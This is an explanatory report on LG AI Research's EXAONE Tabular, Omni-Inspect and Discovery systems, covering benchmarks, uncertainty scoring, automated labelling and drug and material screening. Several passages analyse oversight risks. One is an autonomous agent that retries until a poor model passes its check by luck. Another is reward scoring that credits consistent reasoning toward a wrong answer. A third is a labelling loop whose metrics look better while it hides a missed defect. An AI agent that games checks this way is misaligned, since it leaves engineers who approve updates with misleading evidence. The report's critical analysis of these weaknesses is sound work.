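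Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues built BeyondArena to test this (*Beyond IID*, 2026). They chose its 142 datasets from 1,128 candidates and split each one to match its real use. Some splits are random. In temporal splits, every row to predict is later than the rows with known results. Grouped splits keep all the rows from one source together, so the model may have to predict for a hospital that is absent from its examples. They compared untuned foundation models with tuned trees and with neural networks trained separately for each dataset.

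The foundation models did best on small tables and random splits. They did worse than the older methods on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data. Their apparent weakness on temporal data was mostly an effect of size, since 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. Once Purucker and colleagues allowed for size, only large tables and grouped splits made a significant difference to the foundation models' rank.

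This is encouraging for LG Innotek, but the study only ranks methods against each other. It shows that change over time hurts foundation models about as much as it hurts tree-based models, and both may still become much less accurate when the glue changes. LG Innotek's remedy is to give the model fresh examples. The first 50 hours after a change produce a fairly small table, and these models are strongest on tables of that size.

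Grouped data is the bigger worry. Factory data is often grouped by lens batch, machine, plant, or the large panel from which a manufacturer cuts many substrates. A model that has learned from three machines may do poorly on a fourth. The size of the problem is uncertain, because one of the foundation models, TabPFN-2.6, did substantially better on grouped data without the study's preparation of the tables. But several of the study's authors helped build TabPFN or TabICLv2, a similar model, so they had no incentive to exaggerate the weakness.

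The choice of split can also change which model looks best. When Purucker and colleagues used random splits on two grouped datasets, the model rankings matched the correct ones only loosely (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means identical). A plant that tests EXAONE Tabular on its own data should therefore hold back whole batches or days of records.

Cheng and colleagues did not include EXAONE Tabular in their study, but they later published its BeyondArena scores. The table converts these scores into the share of comparisons that EXAONE Tabular should win against three tuned methods. One of them, RealMLP, is a neural network that needs training for each dataset.

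| Opponent | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 90% | 68% |
| LightGBM | 87% | 63% |
| RealMLP | 82% | 53% |

LG's model still comes out ahead, but by much less. In regression, EXAONE Tabular wins more often, but LightGBM does slightly better on improvability (7.9% against 8.2%, where lower is better). A plant that predicts a measurement such as lens tilt has good reason to try both.

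The scores do not show how much of the narrowing in the lead is due to changing conditions. Cheng and colleagues give no separate results for EXAONE Tabular on temporal or grouped data. The benchmarks also differ in table size, with over 100,000 rows in 27 of BeyondArena's 142 datasets, compared with two of TabArena's 51. Neither benchmark reproduces LG Innotek's situation, in which a process changes and the model receives two days of new examples. The company could test this by replaying past process changes from its own records.

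### Deciding whether to stop a line

EXAONE Tabular returns probabilities and ranges so that an AI agent in the factory can judge how far to trust a prediction and what to do next, according to 김. The basic calculation is simple. Let p be the probability that the line has a fault, L the loss if it keeps running with the fault, and S the cost of stopping to check. If stopping prevents the loss, the agent should stop the line when

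p × L > S, or equivalently p > S / L

Suppose stopping the line costs 4 million won in lost production, and running with a bad glue setting until the next inspection costs 50 million won in scrapped cameras. The line should stop when the probability of a fault exceeds 4/50, or 8%. At 5%, the expected loss from continuing is 2.5 million won, so the line should keep running. At 12%, it is 6 million won, so the line should stop. A model that output only the more likely outcome would give "no fault" in both cases.

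For a measurement, the agent can use the predicted range to calculate the probability of exceeding the tolerance. If the tolerance for lens tilt is 0.3 degrees and the model predicts a 94% chance that the tilt will be below that, the chance of exceeding it is 6%.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the cases the model puts at 5% turn out to be faults. If the true rate is 15%, the agent keeps the line running at an expected loss of 7.5 million won when stopping it would have cost 4 million. Purucker and colleagues found that correcting the probabilities afterward improved most of the models they tested on problems with three or more classes. But the correction requires cases with known results, which are scarcest just after a process change, when the old correction is least reliable.

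If each row of the table is one camera, EXAONE Tabular gives a separate defect probability for each camera. If that probability is 2% for each of 1,000 cameras, the expected number of defects is 20. That could mean about 20 scattered failures in every 1,000, or a 2% chance that a bad batch of glue ruins all 1,000. The individual probabilities are the same in both cases, but only the second is a reason to consider stopping the line.

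Engineers can get the probability they need by having each row represent a batch instead of a camera. But if the line makes one batch an hour, the model gets only 50 examples in 50 hours, half the minimum for a dataset in BeyondArena.

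## EXAONE Omni-Inspect: visual inspection that updates itself

EXAONE Omni-Inspect is LG AI Research's system for finding defects in photographs. Many defects show up only in a picture, so EXAONE Tabular, which works from numbers, can miss them. For example, a phone camera with a scratched lens may have normal readings for glue temperature and press pressure. LG describes Omni-Inspect both as a model that can inspect a new product without retraining and as a system in which an AI agent does the retraining, and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

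LG has published far more about the retraining. *From Labeling to Deployment* (Kim, Koh and colleagues, 2026), an article on the institute's website, explained it step by step. The article appeared twelve days before the launch and linked to a demonstration under the Omni-Inspect name.

### Why inspection models need so much upkeep

At an inspection station, a camera photographs each part, and a neural network sorts the photograph into one of two classes, which engineers call OK and NG ("no good"). The network learns the difference from photographs that people have labelled. LG's affiliates have used AI to inspect parts and finished products for about five years, according to 황. LG Innotek needed to find microscopic defects across more than 100 processes, according to Intel's *LG Innotek Drives Manufacturing with AI Inspection*. The graphics processors cost too much to put on every line,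 so workers also checked products by eye. (Intel sells chips for this kind of work, so it had a reason to stress the cost.)

Distribution shift affects these networks too. If the factory switches to a lens with a bluer coating or replaces an ageing lamp, every photograph changes, and the network may start rejecting good cameras. It may also let a new kind of defect through because it has no examples of it.

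The usual remedy is again to collect new photographs and retrain the network, which takes weeks to months for each new product or process, according to 장. Kim and colleagues see labelling as the bottleneck. Software can already pick out the images that are hard for a network, but skilled people must still sort through tens of thousands of images, and two people may label the same mark differently.

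Defects are also rare, so examples are slow to accumulate, as they are for EXAONE Tabular. 류 (2026) adds in *에이아이매틱스가 '월드모델'로 제조 현장 문제 푸는 법* that manufacturers repair faulty products and ship them straight away, which leaves even fewer examples. AIMatics, the Korean company in 류's article, instead trains its model on normal products and looks for anything that differs from them. Such a model needs no pictures of defects, but it may also flag a harmless change such as the bluer coating.

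### Choosing which images to label

LG's framework first selects the photographs from which the inspection network would learn most. It uses a method called Monte Carlo dropout to separate them from photographs spoiled by reflections or sensor noise, from which it would learn little. Kim and colleagues argue that simply choosing photographs where the network's probabilities are close to 50/50 would collect both kinds.

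Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units. Developers normally use it only during training, so that afterward the same picture always gets the same answer. LG leaves it on and runs each picture through the network several times. Each pass uses a slightly different version of the network and gives slightly different probabilities. These probabilities tend to vary more for pictures unlike those in the training data.

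The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If p is the probability of NG, then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result is 0 bits when the network is certain and 1 bit at 50/50. LG's software works out the following:

- total uncertainty = the entropy of the average probability across the passes
- ambiguity of the image = the average of the entropies of the separate passes
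- gap in the model's knowledge = total uncertainty − ambiguity of the image

Suppose one pass gives 95% OK and 5% NG, and another gives 5% OK and 95% NG. The average is 50/50, with an entropy of 1.00 bit, but each pass is confident, with an entropy of 0.29 bits. The difference of 0.71 bits is high, so the picture is sent for labelling.

If both passes instead give 50/50, total uncertainty is again 1.00 bit, but the average entropy is also 1.00 bit, so the difference is zero. Every version of the network gives the same uncertain prediction, perhaps because glare covers the mark, so a label would not help much. The simple rule would have treated these two pictures alike.

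The table adds the pair of results that Kim and colleagues use as an illustration, and a case where the network is consistently confident.

| First pass (OK/NG) | Second pass (OK/NG) | Total uncertainty | Ambiguity of the image | Gap in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 5/95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 80/20 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 95/5 | 95/5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

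The last row shows a weakness in the measure, which responds to disagreement between passes rather than to error. If a new defect looks so much like a good lens that every pass gives 95% OK, the score is zero and the picture never reaches the labelling database. The factory would learn of the defect from a later test or a customer.

To find such cases earlier, the factory has to recheck a random sample of accepted cameras, which takes a lot of work when misses are rare. If one accepted camera in 1,000 has a missed defect, the factory would have to recheck about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

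The method also takes more computing, since twenty passes need about 20 times as much as one. Kim and colleagues want the selection to happen in real time but do not give the number of passes. They also do not explain what happens to a camera whose picture is ambiguous. The picture may be useless for training, but the factory still has to decide whether to ship the camera, perhaps by taking a second photograph under different light.

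### The one published result

In the only accuracy comparison Kim and colleagues report, a network trained on images chosen this way was right 93.13% of the time, compared with 88.29% for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen images. The first network's error rate was 41% lower.

That is a large improvement for the same amount of data, but a random sample contains hardly any defects when they are rare, so almost any method that selects unusual pictures will beat it. A comparison with the simple 50/50 rule would be more useful, since Kim and colleagues present their method as an improvement on it. They give no result for that rule, so it could account for most of the gain.

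They also leave out the dataset, the number of images and the share of defects. On a line with one defect in 1,000, a network that passed every camera would be 99.9% accurate. A network with an error rate of 6.87% would misclassify about 69 of every 1,000 cameras, and nearly all of those would be good cameras that it rejected. LG's test set therefore probably had a much higher share of defects than a normal line, or consisted mainly of difficult images.

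A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the network makes. In a test with 1,000 good and 1,000 defective cameras, 93.13% accuracy means about 137 mistakes. These could all be good cameras sent back for a second look, or defective ones shipped to customers. LG has not published the missed-defect rate, which a phone maker would probably ask for first.

### A vision-language model as the labeller

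A vision-language model labels the selected pictures in place of a skilled inspector. It receives each picture along with reference photographs of normal products and a prompt describing the product and what to inspect. It compares the picture with the reference photographs area by area on a grid. If it finds a defect, it gives the location and explains in writing what is wrong.

The explanation makes the label easier to check. An engineer who reads "dark line at the lower edge, absent from the reference" knows where to look. But a model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong label, so the explanation is not evidence that the label is right.

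LG trains the labelling model in three stages:

1. The model learns the basic task from public defect data such as Real-IAD, a collection of photographs showing industrial products from several angles. It learns to point to the grid squares that contain a defect and to describe the difference from a normal product in a standard format.
2. It then trains on photographs from real factories. These come in OK and NG pairs, with the defect's location and a written account of the difference between the two.
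3. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The last stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that developers first used to improve mathematical reasoning in language models. The model writes several answers about the same picture, and the program compares each score with the average for the group:

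advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two alone. LG gives points for finding the correct location and cause of a defect, and for reasoning that stays consistent up to the final answer. Only the points for location and cause depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model could earn the consistency points with reasoning that supports a wrong answer throughout.

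People had to mark and explain the defects in the factory photographs before the model could learn from them. LG's method reduces later labelling but requires careful labelling at the start. It is unclear how often a factory would have to repeat the second stage. If every new product needed its own pairs and explanations, the method would save much less work.

LG has not published the labelling model's accuracy, which is the most important number missing from the article. *MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, gives some reason for caution. It tested vision-language models with 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 industrial images. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, averaging 74.9%, but it was much better at recognising the product than at locating the defect. That score is a poor estimate of how LG's labeller would do now, because GPT-4o dates from 2024, current models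 are far stronger, and LG trained its model for this one job. The result still shows that a model can be good with images in general and weak at finding defects.

The labeller also gets unusually hard pictures, because the previous step picks those that are difficult for the inspection network. A score on ordinary photographs would probably overstate the labeller's accuracy on these harder ones. The fairest test would compare its labels with those of several experienced inspectors on the selected pictures alone.

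### Training when some labels are wrong

Kim and colleagues expect some of the automatic labels to be wrong, so the software next checks them to limit the effect of errors. It converts each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together, and compares the picture's label with those of its nearest neighbours. If a picture is labelled NG but is almost identical to a group of pictures labelled OK, the software puts it in a "noisy" set. Pictures whose labels agree with their neighbours' go into a "clean" set.

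The network learns from the clean set in the ordinary way, with a penalty called cross-entropy:

penalty = −ln(probability that the network gave to the label)

The penalty is 0.11 if the network gave the label a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave the label 10%. A wrong label can therefore do a lot of harm, because the network may correctly give it a low probability and receive a large penalty.

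For the noisy set, LG changes the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 0.2, for instance, the 2.30 would become 0.46. It also uses a technique called mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels:

new picture = λ × clean picture + (1 − λ) × noisy picture

new label = λ × clean label + (1 − λ) × noisy label

With λ at 0.7, a clean OK picture and a doubtful NG picture become one blended picture labelled "70% OK, 30% NG". The network still learns from the doubtful picture, but it cannot simply memorise its label.

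This should work well against scattered mistakes. If the labeller misjudges one picture in a group of 20 similar ones, the labels on the other 19 outvote it. It would not help if the labeller made the same mistake on all 20. Suppose it mistakes the reflection from a new lens coating for a smear and labels every such picture NG. Their labels all match, so the wrong labels go into the clean set and count in full.

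The software can also mistake a correct label for a wrong one. The first few pictures of a hairline crack may be nearly identical to pictures of good lenses. If the labeller rightly marks them NG, the neighbour rule would treat those labels as suspect, and the software would reduce their influence. LG's example of a noisy label is an NG picture surrounded by OK ones, which is also how a new and subtle defect would appear. Whether the software makes this mistake depends on how well the embedding separates fine cracks from clean glass, and LG has not reported any tests of that.

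### The agent and the person who approves

A language-model agent runs all of this by calling a tool for each stage: collecting uncertain pictures, labelling them, storing the data, starting the training, checking the new network in simulation and installing it. If training fails or the new network does badly, the agent can change the training settings or the mix of data and try again, whereas an ordinary script would stop when something unexpected happened.

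If the agent uses the same check each time it tries again, a poor network becomes more likely to pass by luck. If 20 versions of the network are all too poor to use and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A factory can guard against this by reserving some pictures for a final test and not letting the agent use them before then. Kim and colleagues do not describe how LG's simulation check is set up.

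Kim and colleagues call the framework "Zero-Human" and "100% autonomous", but their article also describes "a final human approval step" before a new network goes onto the inspection equipment. They explain that the agent can deploy a network by itself, but LG added the approval to verify that deployment is safe. Engineers can also step in earlier. They can tell the agent in ordinary language to concentrate on a certain type of defect, or change the labelling criteria and the threshold for retraining.

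As published, the system prepares an update by itself and installs it after a person approves. Only rollback is fully automatic. If the new network's performance falls below a set level, the agent restores the previous network and records what happened in an audit log.

Rollback protects best against a bad update. It is less useful after a change on the line, because the previous network may be just as unsuited to the new coating, which is why the factory replaced it. Rollback also goes back only one version, so if a blind spot has developed over five updates, the previous network has most of it too.

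The value of the approval depends on what the person sees. A summary showing that accuracy has risen from 93% to 94% gives an engineer little reason to refuse. It would be much more informative to show pictures that the old and new networks classify differently, especially those that the old network rejected and the new one accepts.

### How mistakes could reinforce themselves

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a network can fall into "confirmation bias" if it trains on wrong labels. LG's design offers some protection because a separate model labels the inspection network's training data. That model has seen different data and works by comparing products with normal ones, so it won't necessarily make the same mistakes as the inspection network.

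But errors in the labelling model can still pass into the inspection network and then disappear from view. Suppose a supplier's lenses start to arrive with a fine crack near the edge that resembles a harmless moulding line:

1. The inspection network has not seen the crack before. Its passes disagree, and the system correctly sends 30 pictures for labelling.
2. The labelling model takes the cracks for moulding lines and labels all 30 OK.
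3. The pictures resemble one another and have the same label, so the neighbour check finds nothing wrong.
4. The inspection network retrains and learns that these lenses are good.
5. Every pass now gives a confident OK. The uncertainty score falls to nearly zero, and the system stops selecting pictures of the crack.

LG's monitoring after deployment tracks the network's results and its uncertainty, and both would look better than before, as if the update had worked. The simulation check might also miss the problem. If its "correct" answers come from the same labelling model, a network that has learned that model's mistake will score higher for it.

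The framework doesn't use inspection results to correct the labelling model, so the mistake could last until someone outside the loop noticed it. People can catch it by labelling the test pictures themselves and by rechecking a random share of accepted products. LG may do both, but Kim and colleagues don't mention either. The engineer who gives final approval can catch this kind of mistake only with evidence that did not come from the labelling model.

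### Which part needs no retraining

At the launch, LG said that Omni-Inspect could inspect a changed product or process without retraining. 장 adds that it needs only images and a prompt. By contrast, Kim and colleagues describe a pipeline whose whole purpose is to retrain a network more quickly, and they do not call any part of it zero-shot.

The two descriptions probably refer to different models. The network that the agent retrains is an ordinary classifier, with fixed classes and no prompt. An engineer can adapt a vision-language model to a new product by changing its instructions and reference pictures. The programme for LG AI Research's own event, *LG AI INSIGHT 2024*, lists a poster on this idea called "Visual Inspection Foundation Model: Change the Prompt, Not the Model". Neither of its two presenters co-wrote the September article, which also suggests that the projects are separate.

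김 describes the agent as a separate system in a report on the launch, which supports this reading. But LG used the Omni-Inspect name for the agent in its demonstration, and 장 treats the agent as part of the product. A customer would need to ask LG whether the product includes the agent.

On 14 October, Byungjun Kang, one of the five researchers behind the September article, gave a talk at Physical AI Tech Week in Seoul that suggested how the prompt-based method might work. 김 (2026), not the 김 who covered the launch, reports in *LG AI연구원, 스스로 판단하는 제조 AI 구현 나선다* that LG has developed a way to study an inspection model's mistakes, find the instruction that contributed to them and propose a correction. When a worker approves the correction, the AI changes the instruction.

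For example, a prompt might tell the model to reject any lens with a dark spot. If the next camera's lens has a small black dot printed on its rim, the model will reject every good lens. The software could trace the rejections to that instruction and suggest adding "ignore the printed dot on the rim". A worker could approve the change in minutes, and the model's parameters would stay the same. The factory would still have to test the new prompt on old pictures, because the model might ignore real dirt on the rim.

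Kang also said LG was still researching how to handle changes on the line without retraining, which is more modest than the launch claim a month earlier. LG has published no accuracy figures for the prompt-based method, for new or familiar products. The method has less public evidence behind it than the retraining pipeline, which has one result.

A factory could use both. A large vision-language model could inspect a new product from the first day while the agent gathered pictures and trained a small classifier to take over, which would need less computing per picture. Kang said that factory equipment often lacks the power to run large models, and that LG is working on ways to shrink them without losing specialised manufacturing vocabulary. He also warned that agents take longer when a job has many steps. That delay would matter little if the agent only ran a nightly update, but a great deal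 if it had to judge every camera as it passed.

### Whether factories are using it

LG planned to start using Omni-Inspect on real inspection lines before the end of 2026, but by early December it does not appear to have announced that it had done so. In October, Kang described a system under development in which agents select data, retrain the model and deploy it. The prompt-correction software was further along, but he did not name a factory that used it.

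Omni-Inspect is easy to confuse with other LG inspection projects. Since the first half of 2026, LG Electronics and South Gyeongsang Province have been working on smart factories for small manufacturers, with EXAONE-based agents for visual inspection, moulding and pressing, and predicting equipment faults. In an August report on the project for the Electronic Times, 김 does not name Omni-Inspect. The project shows that LG is taking inspection AI outside its own group, but not that Omni-Inspect is in use.

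LG is also not the first to offer inspection AI that retrains itself. The Korean company 아이벡스, which combines AI with industrial robots, already had about 20 customers for a self-retraining product in June 2026, according to *AI가 알아서 학습"…아이벡스, 고객 20여곳 확보* (진, 2026). LG's approach may still be better, particularly if its labelling model can handle defects it has not seen before. LG could settle much of this by running the new system alongside its existing inspection on a working line for a few weeks and having people check every camera on which the two disagreed, plus a random sample of those both accepted.

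## EXAONE Discovery: searching for new materials and medicines

EXAONE Discovery helps chemists decide which substances to make, such as a cosmetic ingredient, a battery material or a drug. LG's *초거대 멀티모달 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 2.0’ 공개* (2023) describes it as a system for reviewing scientific literature, designing the structure of a material, and predicting the reactions that would synthesize it. LG expected the system to cut the trial syntheses in a project from more than 10,000 to a few dozen, but it has not published counts from a finished project.

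LG has published research on some of the steps involved. It has described others only in announcements and to the press.

### Reading molecules from documents

Much chemical knowledge is recorded in drawings. A patent may show a molecule as a diagram labeled "m3" and give its melting point in a table ten pages later. A text search would find the melting point but not the molecule. Discovery extracts the structures from the drawings, gives each one an identifier, and lets a researcher ask about "m3" in ordinary language, according to Asia Business Daily's *Reviewing 40 Million Substances in a Single Day* (2026).

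*Release of MolMole, an AI That Understands Chemical Molecular Structural Formula Information* (Jo, Chun and Kim, 2025) presents LG's software for reading structural formulas. MolMole comes from the institute's work on "deep document understanding", which LG names as the technology that lets Discovery learn from papers.

Software of this kind has to find each drawing on the page, work out which lines are bonds and which letters are atoms, and convert the result into a form that other programs can use. One common form is SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is CCO. Acetaldehyde, a toxic chemical that the body makes from ethanol, is CC=O, with the equals sign marking a double bond. If the software misses one of the two lines in that bond, it records ethanol and attaches acetaldehyde's measurements to it.

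LG registered a patent, number 2869378 according to DigitalToday, on the whole sequence from reading documents to predicting new substances. LG says the patent means that anyone offering researchers a similar system that takes questions in ordinary language would need a licence, but no court appears to have tested this. The patent does not show that Discovery's predictions are accurate.

### Predicting what a molecule will do

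To predict a property such as solubility, a neural network usually treats a molecule as a graph, in which the atoms are points and the bonds are links between them. Each atom starts with a list of numbers describing it, such as its element and charge. The network then updates each list using the atoms bonded to it:

new h_i = U(h_i, sum of M(h_j, b_ij) over all atoms j bonded to i)

Here h_i is the list for atom i, b_ij is the type of bond between atoms i and j, and M and U are small networks that training adjusts. After one round, an atom's list reflects its immediate neighbours, and after three rounds it reflects atoms three bonds away. The network then combines the lists for all the atoms and predicts the property. LG has not said which network Discovery uses, but this design is common.

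A flat graph leaves out the molecule's shape, which affects whether a drug fits its target. Ko (2025), in *[AAAI-25] Study on Denoising Distillation Model Using 3D Coordinates*, describes LG research on this problem. In denoising, developers shift a molecule's atoms slightly at random and train a network to recover their correct positions, which teaches it what realistic shapes look like. In distillation, a second network learns to imitate the first. If the second network needs only the flat graph, it can use some of what the first learned about shape without anyone computing each new molecule's shape, which would save time in a large search. If each shape took ten seconds to compute, 420,000 of them would take one processor 49 days.

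*A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes property predictors as stand-ins for measurements of a drug's potency and safety. In materials research, they replace or supplement simulations and large-scale experiments. They are most reliable for molecules similar to those that chemists have already measured. This problem of distribution shift is harder to avoid here than in a factory because the purpose of the search is to find something new.

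A useful substance also has to meet several requirements at once. If a separate predictor checks each requirement, adding predictors removes more bad candidates but also loses more good ones. For example, if each predictor passes 90% of the compounds that meet its requirement and the errors are independent, three predictors together pass 73% of the good compounds and eight pass 43%.

### Proposing candidates and planning experiments

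Discovery can find candidates by screening and ranking a list of compounds, as it did for Rhamsydil, or by designing compounds to hit performance targets that a researcher sets, as The Investor (2026) reports. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) describes two common kinds of model for such design: diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a structure, and language models, which can write a molecule as text. Developers can steer both toward a desired property.

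LG's strongest public result for design is second place on LeMat-GenBench, a benchmark that scores AI-generated crystal structures for physical stability, novelty compared with known materials, and diversity. LG announced the result at the ICML conference in July 2026. According to LG AI Research, Sehee Han, head of its Materials Intelligence Lab, said the result put LG's AI among the world's best "at discovering practical new materials".

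The benchmark score applies to crystals, which are repeating arrangements of atoms found in many battery materials. It has little bearing on drugs or cooling fluids, which consist of separate molecules. A stable, novel crystal may still be useless or too difficult to make.

Chemists have to be able to make a candidate at reasonable cost. If a synthesis has five steps and each converts 70% of the material, only 17% of the starting material ends up in the final product. LG says Discovery predicts the results of synthesis, but the company has not published how often those predictions are right.

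At the launch, LG also explained how its chemistry AI would choose experiments for the planned laboratory, where robots would carry them out. It would propose the most informative experiments first, testing closely where candidates look promising and more widely where it has little information, according to 김. A standard way to balance the two is to give each candidate a score:

score = predicted performance + κ × uncertainty

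The number κ sets how much the search favours candidates whose performance is uncertain. Suppose candidate A has a predicted performance of 8.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and candidate B has 7.0 with an uncertainty of 1.5. With κ at 0, the software would test A first. With κ at 1, A scores 8.2 and B scores 8.5, so it would test B first. LG has not published the rule it uses.

The AI is also supposed to predict chemical hazards and propose only experiments that the equipment can carry out, for example ones within its temperature and pressure limits. Park Je-seop, who leads the use of AI in research at LG Chem, said researchers must keep the final decision and use the results to form new hypotheses. Of the four levels of autonomy, Discovery's current projects are at the one where the AI recommends and people decide what to make.

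### Rhamsydil and the 22 months

LG AI Research and LG Household & Health Care, the group's cosmetics company, found the candidate hair-loss ingredient Rhamsydil by screening more than 420,000 compounds in one day. Nam compares this with the 22 months that discovery typically takes.

LG had already used the 22-month figure when it announced its patent in February 2026, to describe a review of candidate substances for cosmetics. The review involved assessing whether each substance would have the required properties, whether it would be easy to synthesise, and whether making it would avoid harmful by-products, according to Financial News' *LG AI Research Registers AI Patent to Accelerate New Materials* (2026). The comparison therefore covers choosing a candidate, but not testing the chosen ingredient on cells or people, or turning it into a product.

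The February reports gave the number of substances as more than 40 million, almost a hundred times the 420,000 given for Rhamsydil. They did not name Rhamsydil, so they may describe a different search. The larger number could also be a translation error, because Korean counts large numbers in units of ten thousand. For Rhamsydil, 420,000 is the safer figure because it comes from LG AI Research's own account of the ingredient.

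A computer could screen either number of compounds in a day, since 420,000 works out to about five per second and 40 million to about 460 per second. If the old process had covered 420,000 compounds in 22 months, it would have handled more than 600 a day, far more than chemists could make and test by hand. It must therefore have examined many fewer compounds or relied mostly on desk and computer work. LG has not said which, or whether the 22 months was measured or estimated.

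LG AI Research says that tests after the screen showed Rhamsydil can prevent hair loss without steroid-derived compounds, and that the findings were presented at the World Congress for Hair Research. The absence of steroids could be a selling point, because finasteride, a widely used hair-loss drug, has a steroid structure. In its statement, LG does not say whether the tests used cells, skin samples or volunteers, how large the effect was, or what the researchers compared Rhamsydil with.

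Those details matter because an ingredient can work on cells in a dish but not on a scalp, for example if it doesn't reach the hair follicles. Faster screening also doesn't shorten human trials, which take months because hair grows only about a centimetre a month.

Reports differ on whether Rhamsydil is on the market. Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Exaone Innovation Cases at the World’s Leading Machine Learning Conference* (2026) described it in July as commercialised. LG said in a statement from the same conference that it was still preparing the ingredient for sale, and The Investor reports that the company displayed samples. In September Jo still described it as under development. As of early December, LG does not appear to have put it on sale.

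### Why screening is only a first step

An invented example shows how much work can remain after a very good screen. Suppose that 10 of 420,000 compounds really work. The model correctly passes nine of them and wrongly passes 0.1% of the other 419,990, which is about 420 compounds. It therefore passes 429 in all, and the share that works is

9 / (9 + 420) = 2.1%

The model is right about 99.9% of the compounds, but 98% of those it recommends do not work. This is because working compounds are so rare that even a tiny error rate, applied to 420,000 compounds, produces many more false leads than there are real ones.

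The table shows how the result changes with the error rate. In each case, the model still finds nine of the ten.

| Share of useless compounds wrongly passed | Useless compounds passed | Total passed | Share of those passed that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,200 | 4,209 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 420 | 429 | 2.1% |
| 0.01% | 42 | 51 | 18% |

The screen still greatly reduces the testing needed. A chemist picking compounds at random would have to test about 42,000 from the full list for each one that worked, but only about 48 from the screened list. A laboratory that can make and test 20 compounds a week would need about five months to test the 429 that passed the screen, compared with four centuries for the full list.

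In the example, a company that picked one of the 429 compounds at random would have about a 2% chance of success. A good ranking would improve the odds, perhaps by a lot. LG has not published the numbers outsiders would need to judge how well Discovery did with Rhamsydil: how many of the 420,000 compounds passed the screen, how many LG Household & Health Care then made, and how many of those worked.

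The model wrongly rejected the tenth compound, so nobody makes it, and the laboratory won't discover the mistake unless it also tests a sample of the rejected compounds.

LG gained a partner for more of the laboratory work on 11 November 2026, when it signed an agreement with the Korea Research Institute of Chemical Technology (KRICT), a public research institute. *AI가 신물질 찾고 과학자가 검증”…화학硏·LG, 연구개발 혁신 맞손* (구, 2026) reports that KRICT plans to test Discovery's candidates by experiment and to explore using the results to improve the model. Lim Woo-hyung said at the signing that a candidate proposed by AI gains research value only when experiments confirm it.

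Data on failed experiments could be as useful as data on successful ones, because scientific papers mostly report compounds that worked, and a model trained on papers gets few examples of compounds that didn't. KRICT could supply those examples if it records failed experiments in a consistent form. The two institutes also plan to work on common standards for chemical data, ahead of a national research data law that takes effect in June 2027. So far the agreement is only a plan to cooperate, and neither institute has announced results.

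### Cooling fluid for data centres

LG AI Research is working with the refiner GS Caltex to find fluids for immersion cooling, in which a data centre submerges its servers in liquid to carry away heat. The liquid must flow well without conducting electricity, catching fire easily or damaging the equipment. These requirements can conflict. For example, oils made of larger molecules are generally harder to ignite but also thicker, so they carry heat away more slowly.

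At ICML, LG said the two companies had "jointly developed" a fluid, and it displayed a sample. 김 describes the work at the September launch as a proof of concept for finding candidates. Discovery recommended candidates likely to meet the performance targets, reportedly in less time than the usual method, though 김 does not say how much less.

A sample of the fluid can be on display while the fluid is still at the proof-of-concept stage, because making a litre of a promising fluid is much easier than showing that servers can run in it for years. LG has not published the fluid's measured properties or named a data centre that uses it. The companies are now widening the search to more materials.

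### Oral peptide drugs

The drug project is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 LG AI Research agreed to develop peptide drugs with D&D Pharmatech, a Korean company that works on GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the best-known obesity injections. Peptides are short chains of amino acids that digestive enzymes break down easily, so companies have mostly sold peptide drugs as injections. The partners want to make them work as tablets, according to *LG ExaOne Advances New Drug Development Model* (Kim, 2026).

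The first target is an obesity drug that reduces fat while preserving muscle, since existing treatments cause patients to lose both. The companies are focusing on macrocyclic peptides, in which the chain forms a large ring. The ring can make them harder for enzymes to break, but Kim says they are particularly difficult to design.

With 20 standard amino acids, a chain of only ten has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences. Checking them all at the Rhamsydil rate of 420,000 a day would take about 67,000 years, so the software has to propose promising sequences based on the structure of the protein that the drug should act on.

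LG AI Research designs the drug candidates. D&D Pharmatech makes, tests and improves them, turns them into tablets, and takes them through animal studies, clinical trials and regulatory approval. D&D Pharmatech's stages account for most of the time and cost of developing a new drug. Even if LG cut design from months to days, clinical trials would take about as long as before. AI would help there mainly by supplying candidates that fail less often.

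The partners have not announced a candidate that has entered animal or human testing. Kim says this is the first time LG AI Research has fully applied its drug-design AI to new drug development, so there is no earlier success rate to judge it by.

### The cancer agent and EXAONE Path

LG AI Research is also working with Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States on an agent that proposes treatments for individual cancer patients. The agent analyses images of tumour tissue, genetic information and data on how cancers respond to drugs. According to 장, it is intended to cut the analysis time from an average of four weeks or more to about a day.

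The partners presented the work as a proof of concept at the American Association for Cancer Research in 2026. Kim says the agent predicts the activity of cancer genes from a single tissue image and then proposes a treatment strategy within a day. It is unclear whether that day includes all the laboratory work. 장's list of inputs suggests that the agent needs a patient's genetic test results, in which case the patient would still have to wait for the laboratory. Predicting the genetic information from the image would avoid that wait, but the treatment would then be based on a prediction instead of a measurement.

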